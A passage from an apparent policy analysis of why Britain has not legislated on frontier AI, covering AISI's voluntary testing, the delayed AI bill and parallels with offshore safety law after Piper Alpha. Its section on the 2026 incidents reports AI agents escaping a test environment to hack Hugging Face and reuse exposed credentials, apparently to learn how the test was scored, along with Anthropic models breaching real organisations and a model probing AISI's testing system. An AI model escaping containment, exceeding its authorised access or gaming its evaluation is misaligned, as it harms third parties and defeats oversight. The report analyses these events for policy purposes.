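Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Andy Burnham, by then Prime Minister, was in New York that week, promoting AISI as a leader in international AI safety.

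The reports describe a request to wait, which is weaker than a legal ban, but a company that depends on American goodwill may see little difference. One American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reports that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of the month, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement. Perhaps the Americans had finished with Astra by then, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

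The block did not last long. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would again test the leading models before release, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that testing had resumed with models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that American developers could now share models with Britain without coming into conflict with the Trump administration.

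According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan partly credited a recent summit with King Charles, where ministers talked to technology executives. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Twelve days later the government promised AISI another £120 million, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. The Greek news site Reporter.gr, in *ΗΠΑ* ("USA"), put AISI's existing budget at about £66 million a year. In 1990 the government planned to spend £35 million a year on offshore safety by 1994/95, roughly £70 million at today's prices. If the Greek figure is right, Britain was already spending about as much on testing AI models by agreement as it had once planned to spend on regulating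 oil platforms by law.

### The case against making AISI a regulator

The simplest way to create a regulator for frontier AI would have been to give AISI legal powers. The Tony Blair Institute argued against this in September 2024, when the government was drafting a bill to make testing compulsory. Its paper had six authors, including a former adviser to the Science Secretary. The Oxford Internet Institute, where two of them worked, lists contributors to the paper from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, although contributing did not mean endorsing every point.

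They argued mainly that companies cooperated with AISI because they trusted it as a technical body that wanted to understand their models, and that they would tell it less if it could also punish them. They compared it to the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's units of measurement but leaves others to prosecute shopkeepers with faulty scales. They proposed that AISI likewise develop tests and standards, become independent of ministers by law and report publicly on whether companies complied. Existing regulators would do most of the enforcing, with ministers imposing penalties in the meantime and perhaps a new regulator later.

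The authors also doubted how much Britain could enforce. Most development happened abroad, fines had limited effect on such rich AI companies, and a ban in Britain alone would do little for safety. They still wanted the bill to include some enforcement powers, to show developers that compliance mattered.

The argument about trust has some force, because companies speak more freely to people who cannot prosecute them. But under the paper's own plan, ministers would impose penalties on the basis of AISI's evidence. Fenwick's lawyers would tell its engineers to be just as careful with AISI's testers as with an inspector, since whatever they said could reach ministers. Separating the testers from the enforcers would make only a modest difference.

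AISI needs companies to trust it enough to invite it back, so it has a reason to be gentle with them. Before Piper Alpha, two members of the Burgoyne committee had worried about a regulator that shared the oil industry's values. There is no good evidence that AISI has softened its findings, and in 2026 it published embarrassing results about models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. But because AISI needs permission to test, it is more exposed to pressure to be lenient than HSE, which can visit sites uninvited.

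AISI did not become independent either. In July 2026 it moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department closest to the Prime Minister (UK government, *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*). That September, Byrne (2026) complained on behalf of a Commons committee that AISI had taken almost two months to answer the committee's request for a meeting, then offered a date when MPs were away (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

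The argument against making AISI a regulator was compatible with having a law. The Tony Blair Institute wanted binding duties on the largest developers to manage risks and report on them, enforced by a body other than AISI.

### Whether the tests made a law seem unnecessary

Ministers used AISI in this way. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give it statutory powers. Answering for DSIT, Feryal Clark (2025, *AI Security Institute*) replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point where people use them. When a peer asked in October about binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025, *AI Security Institute*) described the institute's research. In 2026 another questioner asked whether the government would change its cyber security bill in response to new models, and Narayan began by praising AISI, according to Westminster Brief. A speaker in Westminster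 Brief's *AI Systems Risks* praised it for checking new technology "without stunting innovation".

Narayan also openly linked access to legislation, saying in his August interview that ministers would consider a law if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. On that reasoning, each successful test was a reason to delay legislation further.

The order of events weakens this explanation. In 2024, when AISI already existed, Labour promised to make testing compulsory, so its leaders did not then think that agreements were enough. And when the agreements failed, no law followed. In the spring of 2024 ministers answered complaints about missing models by pointing to new promises. In the autumn of 2026 they negotiated with Washington and gave AISI more money. If ministers did not legislate either when access worked or when it didn't, access cannot have been their main reason. It did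 give them a respectable answer to awkward questions, which probably made delay easier.

Some also argued that a law would have endangered the access Britain already had. The Tony Blair Institute warned that a rushed law could damage the productive relationship between AISI and developers. In his statement on the renaming, Kyle said that AISI's work was rooted in its partnerships with the companies. A developer that resented a British law could have stopped offering more than the law required, or released its models later in Britain than elsewhere.

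But Britain lost access in September 2026 under pressure from the American government, even though it had held back from passing any such law for three years. It is less clear whether a legal power would have helped. A British law could have required OpenAI and Anthropic to let AISI test a model before they sold it in Britain, while their own government asked them to wait. The companies might have delayed the British launch until both governments were satisfied, which would at least have kept untested models off the British market. Or the Trump administration, which was hostile to international AI rules, might have treated the law as an attack on American companies.

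The fear of losing access was reasonable, but it was mostly about what Washington might do. An agreement with a company gave little protection against that, and a law that depended on the same company's cooperation would also give little.

### Whether the tests built the expertise a law would need

The best defence of the years of voluntary testing is that officials gained experience that nobody drafting a licensing law in 2023 could have drawn on. AISI's staff have now tested several generations of models, caught some of them cheating and worked out parts of a safety case. Since December 2025 AISI has also coordinated an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, according to a minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), and the network's members include the United States and the European Union.

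This expertise covers only some of what a regulator does. AISI's job, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks and to develop ways of reducing them. Its testers don't have to judge whether a company's managers take safety seriously, gather evidence that would stand up in court or block a launch over the chief executive's objections. A new regulator would have to find those skills elsewhere, most obviously at HSE and ONR.

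AISI's knowledge also goes out of date quickly. If the abilities of frontier models really double every four months, a team without new models for a year would be studying systems about an eighth as capable as the latest ones. AISI needs access to new models to keep its knowledge current, and because that access is voluntary, its expertise is less secure than it looks.

Britain could have legislated while its officials were still learning to assess AI. Some of HSE's inspectors had practised on the chemical industry's reports, which they could not reject, before they judged any offshore safety cases. Parliament could have given officials similar practice with AI by requiring developers to submit their test results and let AISI repeat the tests, while leaving all release decisions to the companies.

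## The frontier AI bill, promised in 2024 and repeatedly postponed

The Conservatives had waited to legislate on AI, but Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) reported the pledge on 13 June. The manifesto also described regulators as "ill-equipped" for technologies that cut across industries, according to Computer Weekly, and promised a Regulatory Innovation Office to help them speed up approvals.

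In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who became Science Secretary after the election, proposed a statutory code that would require AI companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, expected the bill to formalise promises companies had already made.

Ministers were vaguer once in office, undertaking in the King's Speech of 17 July only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) gives a bill title in brackets after most promises of legislation, but not after this one. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) noted that the government had not proposed a specific law. The Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King's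 Speech?* counts 40 bills in the programme, so ministers had got further with many of their other plans.

### What the short bill would have required

Ministers never published a draft, so the best sources on the bill are Kyle's public statements and later newspaper reports. He told a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024 that the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code". He said the bill would make such agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. He promised the legislation within a year, according to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, which quotes the newspaper's report.

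Kyle reassured the companies that this would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which everybody adds an extra demand, Computing reports. In December he told MPs that the law would not make the conditions for safety testing any stricter (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*).

The bill would have required companies to hand over their models for AISI to test, according to The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (2025). City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reports the same requirement but seems to rely on the same unnamed Labour sources, so it adds little confirmation.

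Suppose this bill had passed before the invented company Fenwick finished its model Heron. The law would have required Fenwick to let AISI test Heron. But if AISI found that Heron gave useful help with a dangerous pathogen, Fenwick could still have sold it, unless the bill included an unreported power to block the sale. Fenwick would not have had to argue that Heron was safe, because finding any danger would have been AISI's job.

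| | Voluntary testing | Short bill, as reported | Offshore safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company let officials examine the system? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who must argue that it is safe? | Nobody | Nobody | The operator |
| What can officials do about a serious danger? | Warn the company and ministers | The same, as far as reports show | Refuse acceptance |
| Can the company go ahead without approval? | Yes | Yes | No |

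One version of the plan came a little closer to a safety case. In a written statement to Parliament on 3 February 2025, Kyle (2025) promised "highly targeted legislation" that would build on the commitments companies had made in Seoul. If the bill had made those commitments binding, Fenwick would have had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would keep Heron within them. But Fenwick would have chosen the thresholds itself, and nothing in Kyle's statement suggests that its explanation would have needed a regulator's approval.

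Why Britain passed no law is a separate question from why the law it planned contained neither a licence nor a safety case. Events after the election cannot explain the planned law's contents, because Kyle was already thinking in terms of shared test data in February 2024. A likelier reason is that Labour proposed to make compulsory what companies had already agreed to do, and no company had agreed to wait for a regulator's approval.

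That approach kept the bill short and gave developers little to object to. AISI had admitted in 2024 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for more advanced models, so ministers would have found it hard to demand one. The offshore regulations of 1992 required formal acceptance, but they followed Piper Alpha, and Kyle had no comparable disaster to cite.

### The first delay and the Trump administration

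Ministers originally meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. On 24 February 2025 The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that they had put it off to align with the Trump administration. The print version, Courea's *No hard proposals' UK bill was delayed by Trump re-election* (2025), cites three Labour sources briefed on the plans, who did not expect the bill before the summer.

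All three sources were anonymous, and Kyle's public statements only partly fit their account. He made his promise at the Financial Times conference the day after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and repeated it two weeks after Trump took office. Three weeks later, after the Paris summit and the renaming of AISI, the newspaper reported the delay. Either ministers changed their minds quickly in February, or Kyle kept repeating the promise after colleagues had begun to doubt it.

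Some people raised the American connection under their own names. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, voiced concern about it in TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, told the Guardian that Britain was placing itself between the United States and the European Union. Both are informed observers, but neither took part in the decision they were describing.

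The reports also conflate the fear that Washington would punish Britain for regulating American companies with the fear that those companies would invest elsewhere. The second could worry a British minister whoever was US president, and it is the one the Guardian's source described, saying that ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI firms. American influence probably contributed to this delay, but there is little public evidence for it.

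The bill may also not have been ready. It had missed its Christmas date before Trump took office, and the words "No hard proposals" in the print headline suggest that ministers had not settled its contents. While they were drafting it in 2024, the Tony Blair Institute warned that experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing and how best to evaluate future systems. Kyle's descriptions of the bill were also unclear. Hersey reports that he promised companies a narrow bill, then told MPs that any legislation would be broad to avoid "over-regulation". He may have meant that the bill would apply to few companies but be worded in general terms.

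Doubt of this kind is a good reason to hesitate before telling developers exactly how to make a model safe, but a weaker reason to postpone compulsory testing, since AISI was already testing models by agreement. Ministers would still have had to decide which models the law covered, when companies had to provide them and what penalty to set, but departments settle questions like these in most bills.

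### The comprehensive bill and copyright

By June 2025 ministers had replaced the short bill with a plan for a "comprehensive" one that would also deal with copyright. The Guardian reported that this delayed legislation by at least another year, and its sources thought the next King's Speech might come in May 2026.

The dispute over copyright had started outside the frontier AI bill. Ministers favoured letting AI companies train models on protected works unless the owner opted out, and artists including Elton John and Paul McCartney campaigned against this. Peers fought the government through a separate data bill, backing an amendment that would make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Kyle refused to give way. He had told the Commons in May that AI and copyright belonged in a comprehensive bill of their own, and in June he promised MPs a cross-party working group.

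Copyright is the best-documented cause of the delays, because the minister publicly linked it to the AI bill. An unnamed government source said the bill was a "vehicle" for finding a solution, and that the work would begin in earnest after the data bill passed.

Linking the safety rules to copyright made them much harder to pass. A duty to submit models for testing would have affected a handful of companies, most of which already cooperated with AISI, whereas copyright set the whole AI industry against authors, musicians, film-makers and newspapers. Under the new plan, the testing rules had to wait until ministers found copyright terms that both sides could tolerate. Kyle had told companies he would avoid this kind of Christmas tree bill, in which many separate measures are attached to one piece of legislation.

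He may not have had an easy alternative. Peers had already tried to attach copyright rules to the data bill, and they would probably have tried again with any AI bill, however short. But ministers could have fought off such amendments, as they were doing with the data bill, if they had wanted the testing law enough.

Public opinion was not holding the government back. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 88% of respondents thought the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. Labour's short bill, as reported, would not have given the government that power.

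### A consultation that did not appear

In September 2025 Liz Kendall replaced Kyle, who became Business Secretary. The bill had already slipped twice under Kyle, so the change of minister did not start the delays. It may have made the promise easier to leave unfulfilled, because Kyle was the minister who had kept repeating it.

The next step should have been a public consultation. In October, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ministers had delayed it into the new year, "if rumours are to be believed" (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). He also reported that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and he expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT. If he was right, the bill had grown to cover a comprehensive range of subjects but still applied only to a narrow set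 of models.

Birtwistle suggested learning from Britain's own safety case industries, but ministers' published plans for AI made no use of the idea.

When MPs debated AI safety on 10 December, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP and former minister, asked for a timetable for the bill (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). She wanted it to require companies to have frontier models evaluated before release and to be open about safety. She did not fully accept the government's view that companies were honouring their international promises.

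Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the government on three grounds:

- The "vast majority" of AI should come under regulation at the point of use, where the risk arises and action is easiest.
- Laws on data protection, equality, competition and online safety already applied to many uses.
- AISI had tested more than 30 models and helped companies to strengthen their safeguards.

On the bill, he gave no date and said the government did not speculate about legislation but would keep Parliament informed about the timing of any consultation.

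Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, challenged Narayan's second point. She knew of no British case about the kind of algorithmic bias that worried her, and doubted that existing law would deal with it. Narayan offered to look at any gap she could identify. His first point did not cover the few developers outside that vast majority, for whom the manifesto had promised rules.

A week later Narayan answered a question about AI systems that might escape human control. According to Westminster Brief, he said that many experts took the possibility seriously and that AISI's role was to build the evidence so that the government could understand the risk. Ministers, who in 2024 had presented AISI's evidence as something a law would secure, now offered it as their answer when asked what they would do.

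### The King's Speech of 2026 and the Regulating for Growth Bill

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. The law firm Lewis Silkin called AI legislation "conspicuous in its absence" in *King's Speech 2026* (2026). The main measure affecting AI was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which the Prime Minister's Office describes in detail in *The King's Speech 2026* (2026).

The bill would strengthen regulators' duty to consider economic growth and let ministers tell each regulator what growth means in its field. HSE is among the regulators it names. The government insisted that regulators would still put their core duties, including safety, first.

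The bill would also let ministers suspend or change existing laws while companies tested new technology under supervision. British shipping law, for example, assumes that a ship has a master and crew on board. A company could test a crewless ship while that rule was suspended, and if the trial succeeded, the government could quickly make the change permanent. The government planned to explore similar trials for AI across several industries.

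These powers would neither help nor hinder a frontier developer much. No British law prohibited Fenwick from releasing Heron, so ministers had no rule to suspend. Like the Acts on spaceflight and self-driving vehicles, the bill would open up activities, in this case by helping people who wanted to use AI where older laws prevented it.

It also shows how much weight ministers gave to growth. In December 2024 Kyle told the Commons science committee that his was "directly an economic Department now" and that regulation could be "too burdensome". He said that £24.3 billion of the £63 billion companies had pledged at an investment summit was directly related to AI (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). Birtwistle told the human rights committee that the government had also asked regulators how they would support growth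 and had committed to cutting the cost of regulation for business by 25%.

However, most of these objections concerned start-ups, and a testing law for a few very large developers would have affected almost no start-ups. Kyle complained about burdensome rules for start-ups and innovators. The Prime Minister's Office cited a finding that nearly a third of people running British AI start-ups were considering moving abroad because of complicated regulation and a shortage of capital.

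Ministers had also used growth as an argument for the law. Westminster Brief reported that in October 2024 Feryal Clark, then a minister at DSIT, said that clear rules would encourage people to adopt AI and that Labour had promised them for this reason. Growth became a reason against the bill only if ministers thought the bill would put off the largest AI companies, and most of the evidence that they did comes from unnamed sources. The growth programme is better evidence of where ministers wanted to spend their effort.

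A shortage of parliamentary time is a poor explanation for the delay. Osborne Clarke's *The UK King's Speech* (2026) counts 37 bills in the new programme, including one to let English mayors charge overnight visitors a levy. Neither Narayan in December nor the minister who answered peers in June blamed the timetable. Political trouble may have mattered a little more. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) describes Keir Starmer as facing his sternest test as Prime Minister that week. But that trouble did not stop his government from introducing many bills longer than an AI bill needed to be.

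### Ministers' defence in the House of Lords

On 4 June 2026 peers debated whether Britain needed an AI law covering all industries (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Watson, a Labour peer, asked why the government had dropped its promise in favour of regulation at the point of use. He argued that Anthropic's Mythos had exposed dangers that begin when a company develops a model. Anthropic had chosen not to release Mythos to the public, but another company might choose differently. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones called the pledge "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation".

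Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that AI was a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators should oversee most of it. She pointed to the Regulating for Growth Bill and to AISI, whose findings had led Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen their safeguards. Lord Harper, a Conservative who had served in the previous government and opposed a single AI regulator, said he had still not heard why ministers had changed their approach and invited her to explain.

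Lloyd answered that regulators understood their own industries, including the risks to consumers and the state of competition. This is a sensible reason for a medical regulator to supervise AI in hospitals, but it does not explain the change. AI was just as general-purpose in 2024, when Labour promised the law, and Clark had said much the same in July 2025, when ministers still planned a bill.

Lord Holmes, the Conservative who had called the debate, asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator. Lloyd replied that consistency was not always the most important principle and that each regulator had its own objectives. A developer such as Fenwick has no competent regulator, and her answer did not solve that problem.

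Ministers had some support. Lord Young, a Conservative, argued that Anthropic's decision to let AISI evaluate Mythos showed that companies had commercial reasons to take safety seriously. That argument depends on every frontier developer making the same choice. He also thought new rules would favour rich companies with compliance departments over small rivals, which is a stronger objection to a law for all AI companies than to one for the largest few.

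The American example had also become less useful to opponents of a bill. Two days earlier Trump had issued an order on reviewing new frontier models before release. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, said the order compelled companies to submit their models, while Lord Taylor treated it as voluntary. British ministers had reportedly shelved a short bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration, which, if Alexander was right, had now adopted something close to it.

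Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, proposed that Parliament take the smaller step of making AISI an independent statutory body, because a future government could otherwise repurpose it or close it overnight. Ministers had promised much the same in 2024. That part of the plan had disappeared with the rest of the bill, even though it did not depend on copyright and would have placed no new duty on any company.

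Alexander asked when the government would begin its consultation and whether it would consider regulating development as well as use. Lloyd finished speaking without giving a date, though she had promised at the start to write to peers about anything she did not cover.

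## The AI incidents of 2026 compared with Piper Alpha

Between April and November 2026, AI models broke into the systems of several organisations, and hackers apparently used AI to attack a large British government department. Nobody is known to have died in these incidents. They were still the closest the industry had come to a founding disaster, and they alarmed ministers who had paid AI little attention a few months earlier.

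### Attacks that began as tests

On 16 July Hugging Face, an American company that runs a website for sharing AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. According to Mondaq (2026), the models escaped the test environment and compromised the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. OpenAI later found that they had also used exposed login details on other online services.

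OpenAI published its own report in August, and METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, published another. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. That is less sinister than theft, but the attack still compromised Hugging Face's systems. In September the American senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

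OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. Mondaq attributes the breaches to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner that mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

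AISI came closer to harm with the model that tried to get into its testing system. It investigated the episode itself and published its account in July. According to Mondaq, AISI's research also suggested that cheating could become harder to detect and more harmful as models improve.

### The attack on the benefits system

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Britain's state pensions and most working-age benefits. It detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November and took many of its online services down as a precaution. On the Saturday it confirmed that the cause was a deliberate attack (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*).

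Regular payments continued at about 2.5 million a day. The online platform for Universal Credit, a benefit that 8.4 million people were receiving in August, came back on 2 December, but people making new claims still had to prove their identity by telephone or in person, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. The department promised to backdate delayed claims, but this would not have helped claimants pay their rent while they waited. It found no evidence that customers' data had been lost. It said in a written answer of 3 December that it had not estimated the cost (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

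The evidence that the hackers used AI is thin. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, told the Liaison Committee of Commons committee chairs that the attack's speed and nature indicated AI tools. Later in the same answer he said the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street's statement that day returned to the weaker word "suggested". *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) points out that the government had not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment, or explained whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. LBC's *Government minister refuses to rule out state involvement in DWP cyberattack* reports that a minister asked about a hostile state would not rule anything out.

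Speed is a reasonable clue that AI was used, but ordinary automated hacking tools are fast too. Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The rise may be real, although victims may also have become quicker to suspect AI. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cites the NCSC's view that the recent AI-assisted attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but exploited no new weaknesses. If the DWP attack was of this kind, maintaining the computers better might have done more to prevent it than licensing the model.

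Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he also asked the DWP for an expert-led review and told the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, to commission a review of every department's cyber defences. Martin could not tell how the investigation differed from what the government normally does after such an attack. The two reviews covered how departments protect themselves, not whether a developer should have released the tools the hackers used.

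### The steps from disaster to law

After Piper Alpha, a shocked public, an inquiry and an existing Act carried Britain from a fire to a safety case law in a little over four years. The 2026 incidents supplied few of the same steps:

| | Piper Alpha | Hugging Face | Anthropic's breaches | AISI's tests | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 167 | None | None | None | None known |
| British victims | Yes | None known | None known | No damage | Benefit claimants |
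| Single identifiable operator | Occidental | OpenAI | Anthropic, with a testing partner | AISI, using companies' models | Attacker unknown |
| Statutory public inquiry | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Finding that regulation had failed | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ready legal vehicle | The 1974 Act | None for developers | None for developers | None for developers | A bill on cyber defences |

Unlike Piper Alpha, the AI incidents of 2026 caused no deaths. The incidents with a known operator also had no known British victims, and in those that did harm British people, nobody knew who the attackers were or which model, if any, they had used. After Piper Alpha, politicians knew both who had died and which company was responsible, so it was clear whom a new law should bind.

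An inquiry might have supplied some of what was missing. Lord Cullen could examine the regulator as well as Occidental, and his criticism of the Department of Energy's inspections did much to discredit the old system. The investigators of 2026 were mostly the companies, outside researchers and AISI. They were well placed to work out what the agents had done, but none of them was responsible for deciding what British law should have required.

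Even a British inquiry like Lord Cullen's would have struggled to find that the regulator had failed, because no British regulator supervised OpenAI's tests. It could only have found that nobody was in charge, which DSIT had more or less admitted in February 2024. It would also have had little power to compel witnesses in San Francisco to testify.

The closest available legislative vehicle was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. But its main purpose was to make hospitals, water companies and other essential services improve their cyber defences.

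### Does Britain need deaths first?

One interpretation is that Britain restricts a lawful industry only after many people have died. Oil platforms and tall buildings both fit this pattern. The earlier death of one worker on Piper Alpha also fits, since it led to a fine but no change in the law. On this view, the incidents of 2026 were similar warnings, and Britain had no frontier AI licensing law because it had not yet had an AI catastrophe.

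It is hard to tell whether the 2026 incidents will lead to a law, because one would probably not have arrived yet. Less than five months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and early December 2026, while the nuclear licensing Act, one of the faster responses, came nearly two years after the Windscale fire.

The reading also doesn't easily explain why Labour promised binding rules in 2024, before any of these incidents had happened. Its leaders evidently wanted a law without a disaster to prompt them, though they may have needed one to finish it. When ministers delayed the bill, no bereaved families were asking them why, as there would have been after a tower block fire. This version is more convincing, but the lack of a catastrophe then explains only why delay was easy, and the original causes of the delay have to be found elsewhere.

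The opposite reading starts from the laws Parliament has passed without a disaster. The Acts on spaceflight and self-driving vehicles are weak precedents, because they opened up activities that companies wanted to start. The change in Burnham's language is more interesting. When he took office in July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he admitted to MPs he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet. By 30 November he was telling them that AI was at a "tipping point" beyond which it could do significant harm. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement called the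 "Manchester Compact".

All of that happened without anyone dying, but it is hard to say how much of it was due to the DWP attack. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He had also just received a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated 29 November. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), he reads out the institute's warning that companies were using AI to build their next models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The DWP attack was evidence of a different danger, that of criminals or hostile states using AI as a tool. The attack probably gave Burnham a good occasion for a speech he already had reasons to make.

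Burnham's proposals changed much less than his language. He wanted people to stay in control of AI, developers to be open about risks, independent experts to check their work, and the technology to serve the public. He asked companies to cooperate and offered them AISI's help. None of this would have stopped a developer in Britain from releasing a model that a regulator thought unsafe. An international agreement would need the United States to take part, and the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his position with that of Donald Trump, who had dismissed the need for guardrails.

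The incidents changed what a Prime Minister said about AI within months, but in early December it was still unclear whether anything short of mass death could produce a law that restricts developers.

### The argument over waiting

If Britain does tend to wait for a catastrophe, that habit may be more dangerous with AI than it was with offshore oil. Piper Alpha was a terrible loss, but the operators of about 200 other offshore installations could apply what the inquiry had learned. Some AI disasters might not leave that chance. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded its weights, and a system that escaped human control might not be recoverable. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI wrote in its letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work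 for much more capable systems. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the G20 summit in November 2027 to act.

The speed of AI progress makes waiting even riskier. Britain took 52 months to get from the Piper Alpha fire to the offshore regulations. If the abilities of frontier models doubled every four months, as AISI estimated earlier in 2026, they would double 13 times in that period, growing about 8,000-fold. The trend is unlikely to hold for that long, but after even a few more doublings, a law written in response to an accident would come into force for models very different from the ones involved.

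This argument depends on how likely an irreversible disaster is, and AISI stressed how uncertain that likelihood was. None of the 2026 incidents was irreversible. The DWP, for example, had its largest benefit platform running again within a week. Someone who thinks the likely harms are reversible can reasonably prefer to let them happen, learn from them and then legislate.

The other reply is that a law made without experience may address the wrong hazard, and the 2026 incidents offer some support for this. Labour's short bill, as newspapers described it, would have made developers hand over their models for testing, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did their damage during tests. Licensing each release would not have prevented the damage either, since it did not depend on a release. Somebody drafting a law in 2024 could easily have treated testing as the safe part of the process.

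Experience can mislead too. After the Sea Gem sank, officials spent years writing detailed offshore rules, and Piper Alpha burned while those rules were in force, which is one reason Britain moved to goal-setting law offshore. A goal-setting duty would have required a developer to consider what its agents might do if they got out of a test. The developer might still have missed the danger, as OpenAI apparently did when it assumed its agents were isolated. The objection about the wrong hazard is therefore strong against a list of required tests but weaker against a general duty to identify and control major risks.

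People can also learn a great deal from near misses, without waiting for deaths, if they hear about them. In 2026 they heard about them partly by luck. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved, and Anthropic found breaches in tests going back to April only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work.

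A duty to report such incidents would not require Parliament to know in advance which danger mattered most. The government already accepted the principle for essential services, which would have to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours under its cyber security bill. Burnham was seeking an international agreement for AI developers to report incidents promptly.

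## The AI agent clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

While the frontier AI bill stalled, the government added a clause on AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which began as an update to the rules that protect essential services from hackers. The clause, added in October 2026, covers incidents in which people may have lost control of an agent. Parliament was still considering the bill in early December, and the clause would have little effect until ministers made further regulations under it.

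### What the bill changes

The bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which Britain adopted while it was still in the European Union. The regulations cover operators of essential services in transport, energy, water, health and digital infrastructure, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing companies. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, all of them must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risks to their computer systems.

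Ministers announced the bill in the King's Speech of July 2024, which also contained their vague promise on AI. When the Commons first debated the bill in January 2026, the minister Ian Murray began by describing a cyber attack on Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records him saying that the attack had delayed 11,000 appointments. Hackers were increasingly getting in through suppliers like Synnovis, which the 2018 rules largely did not cover.

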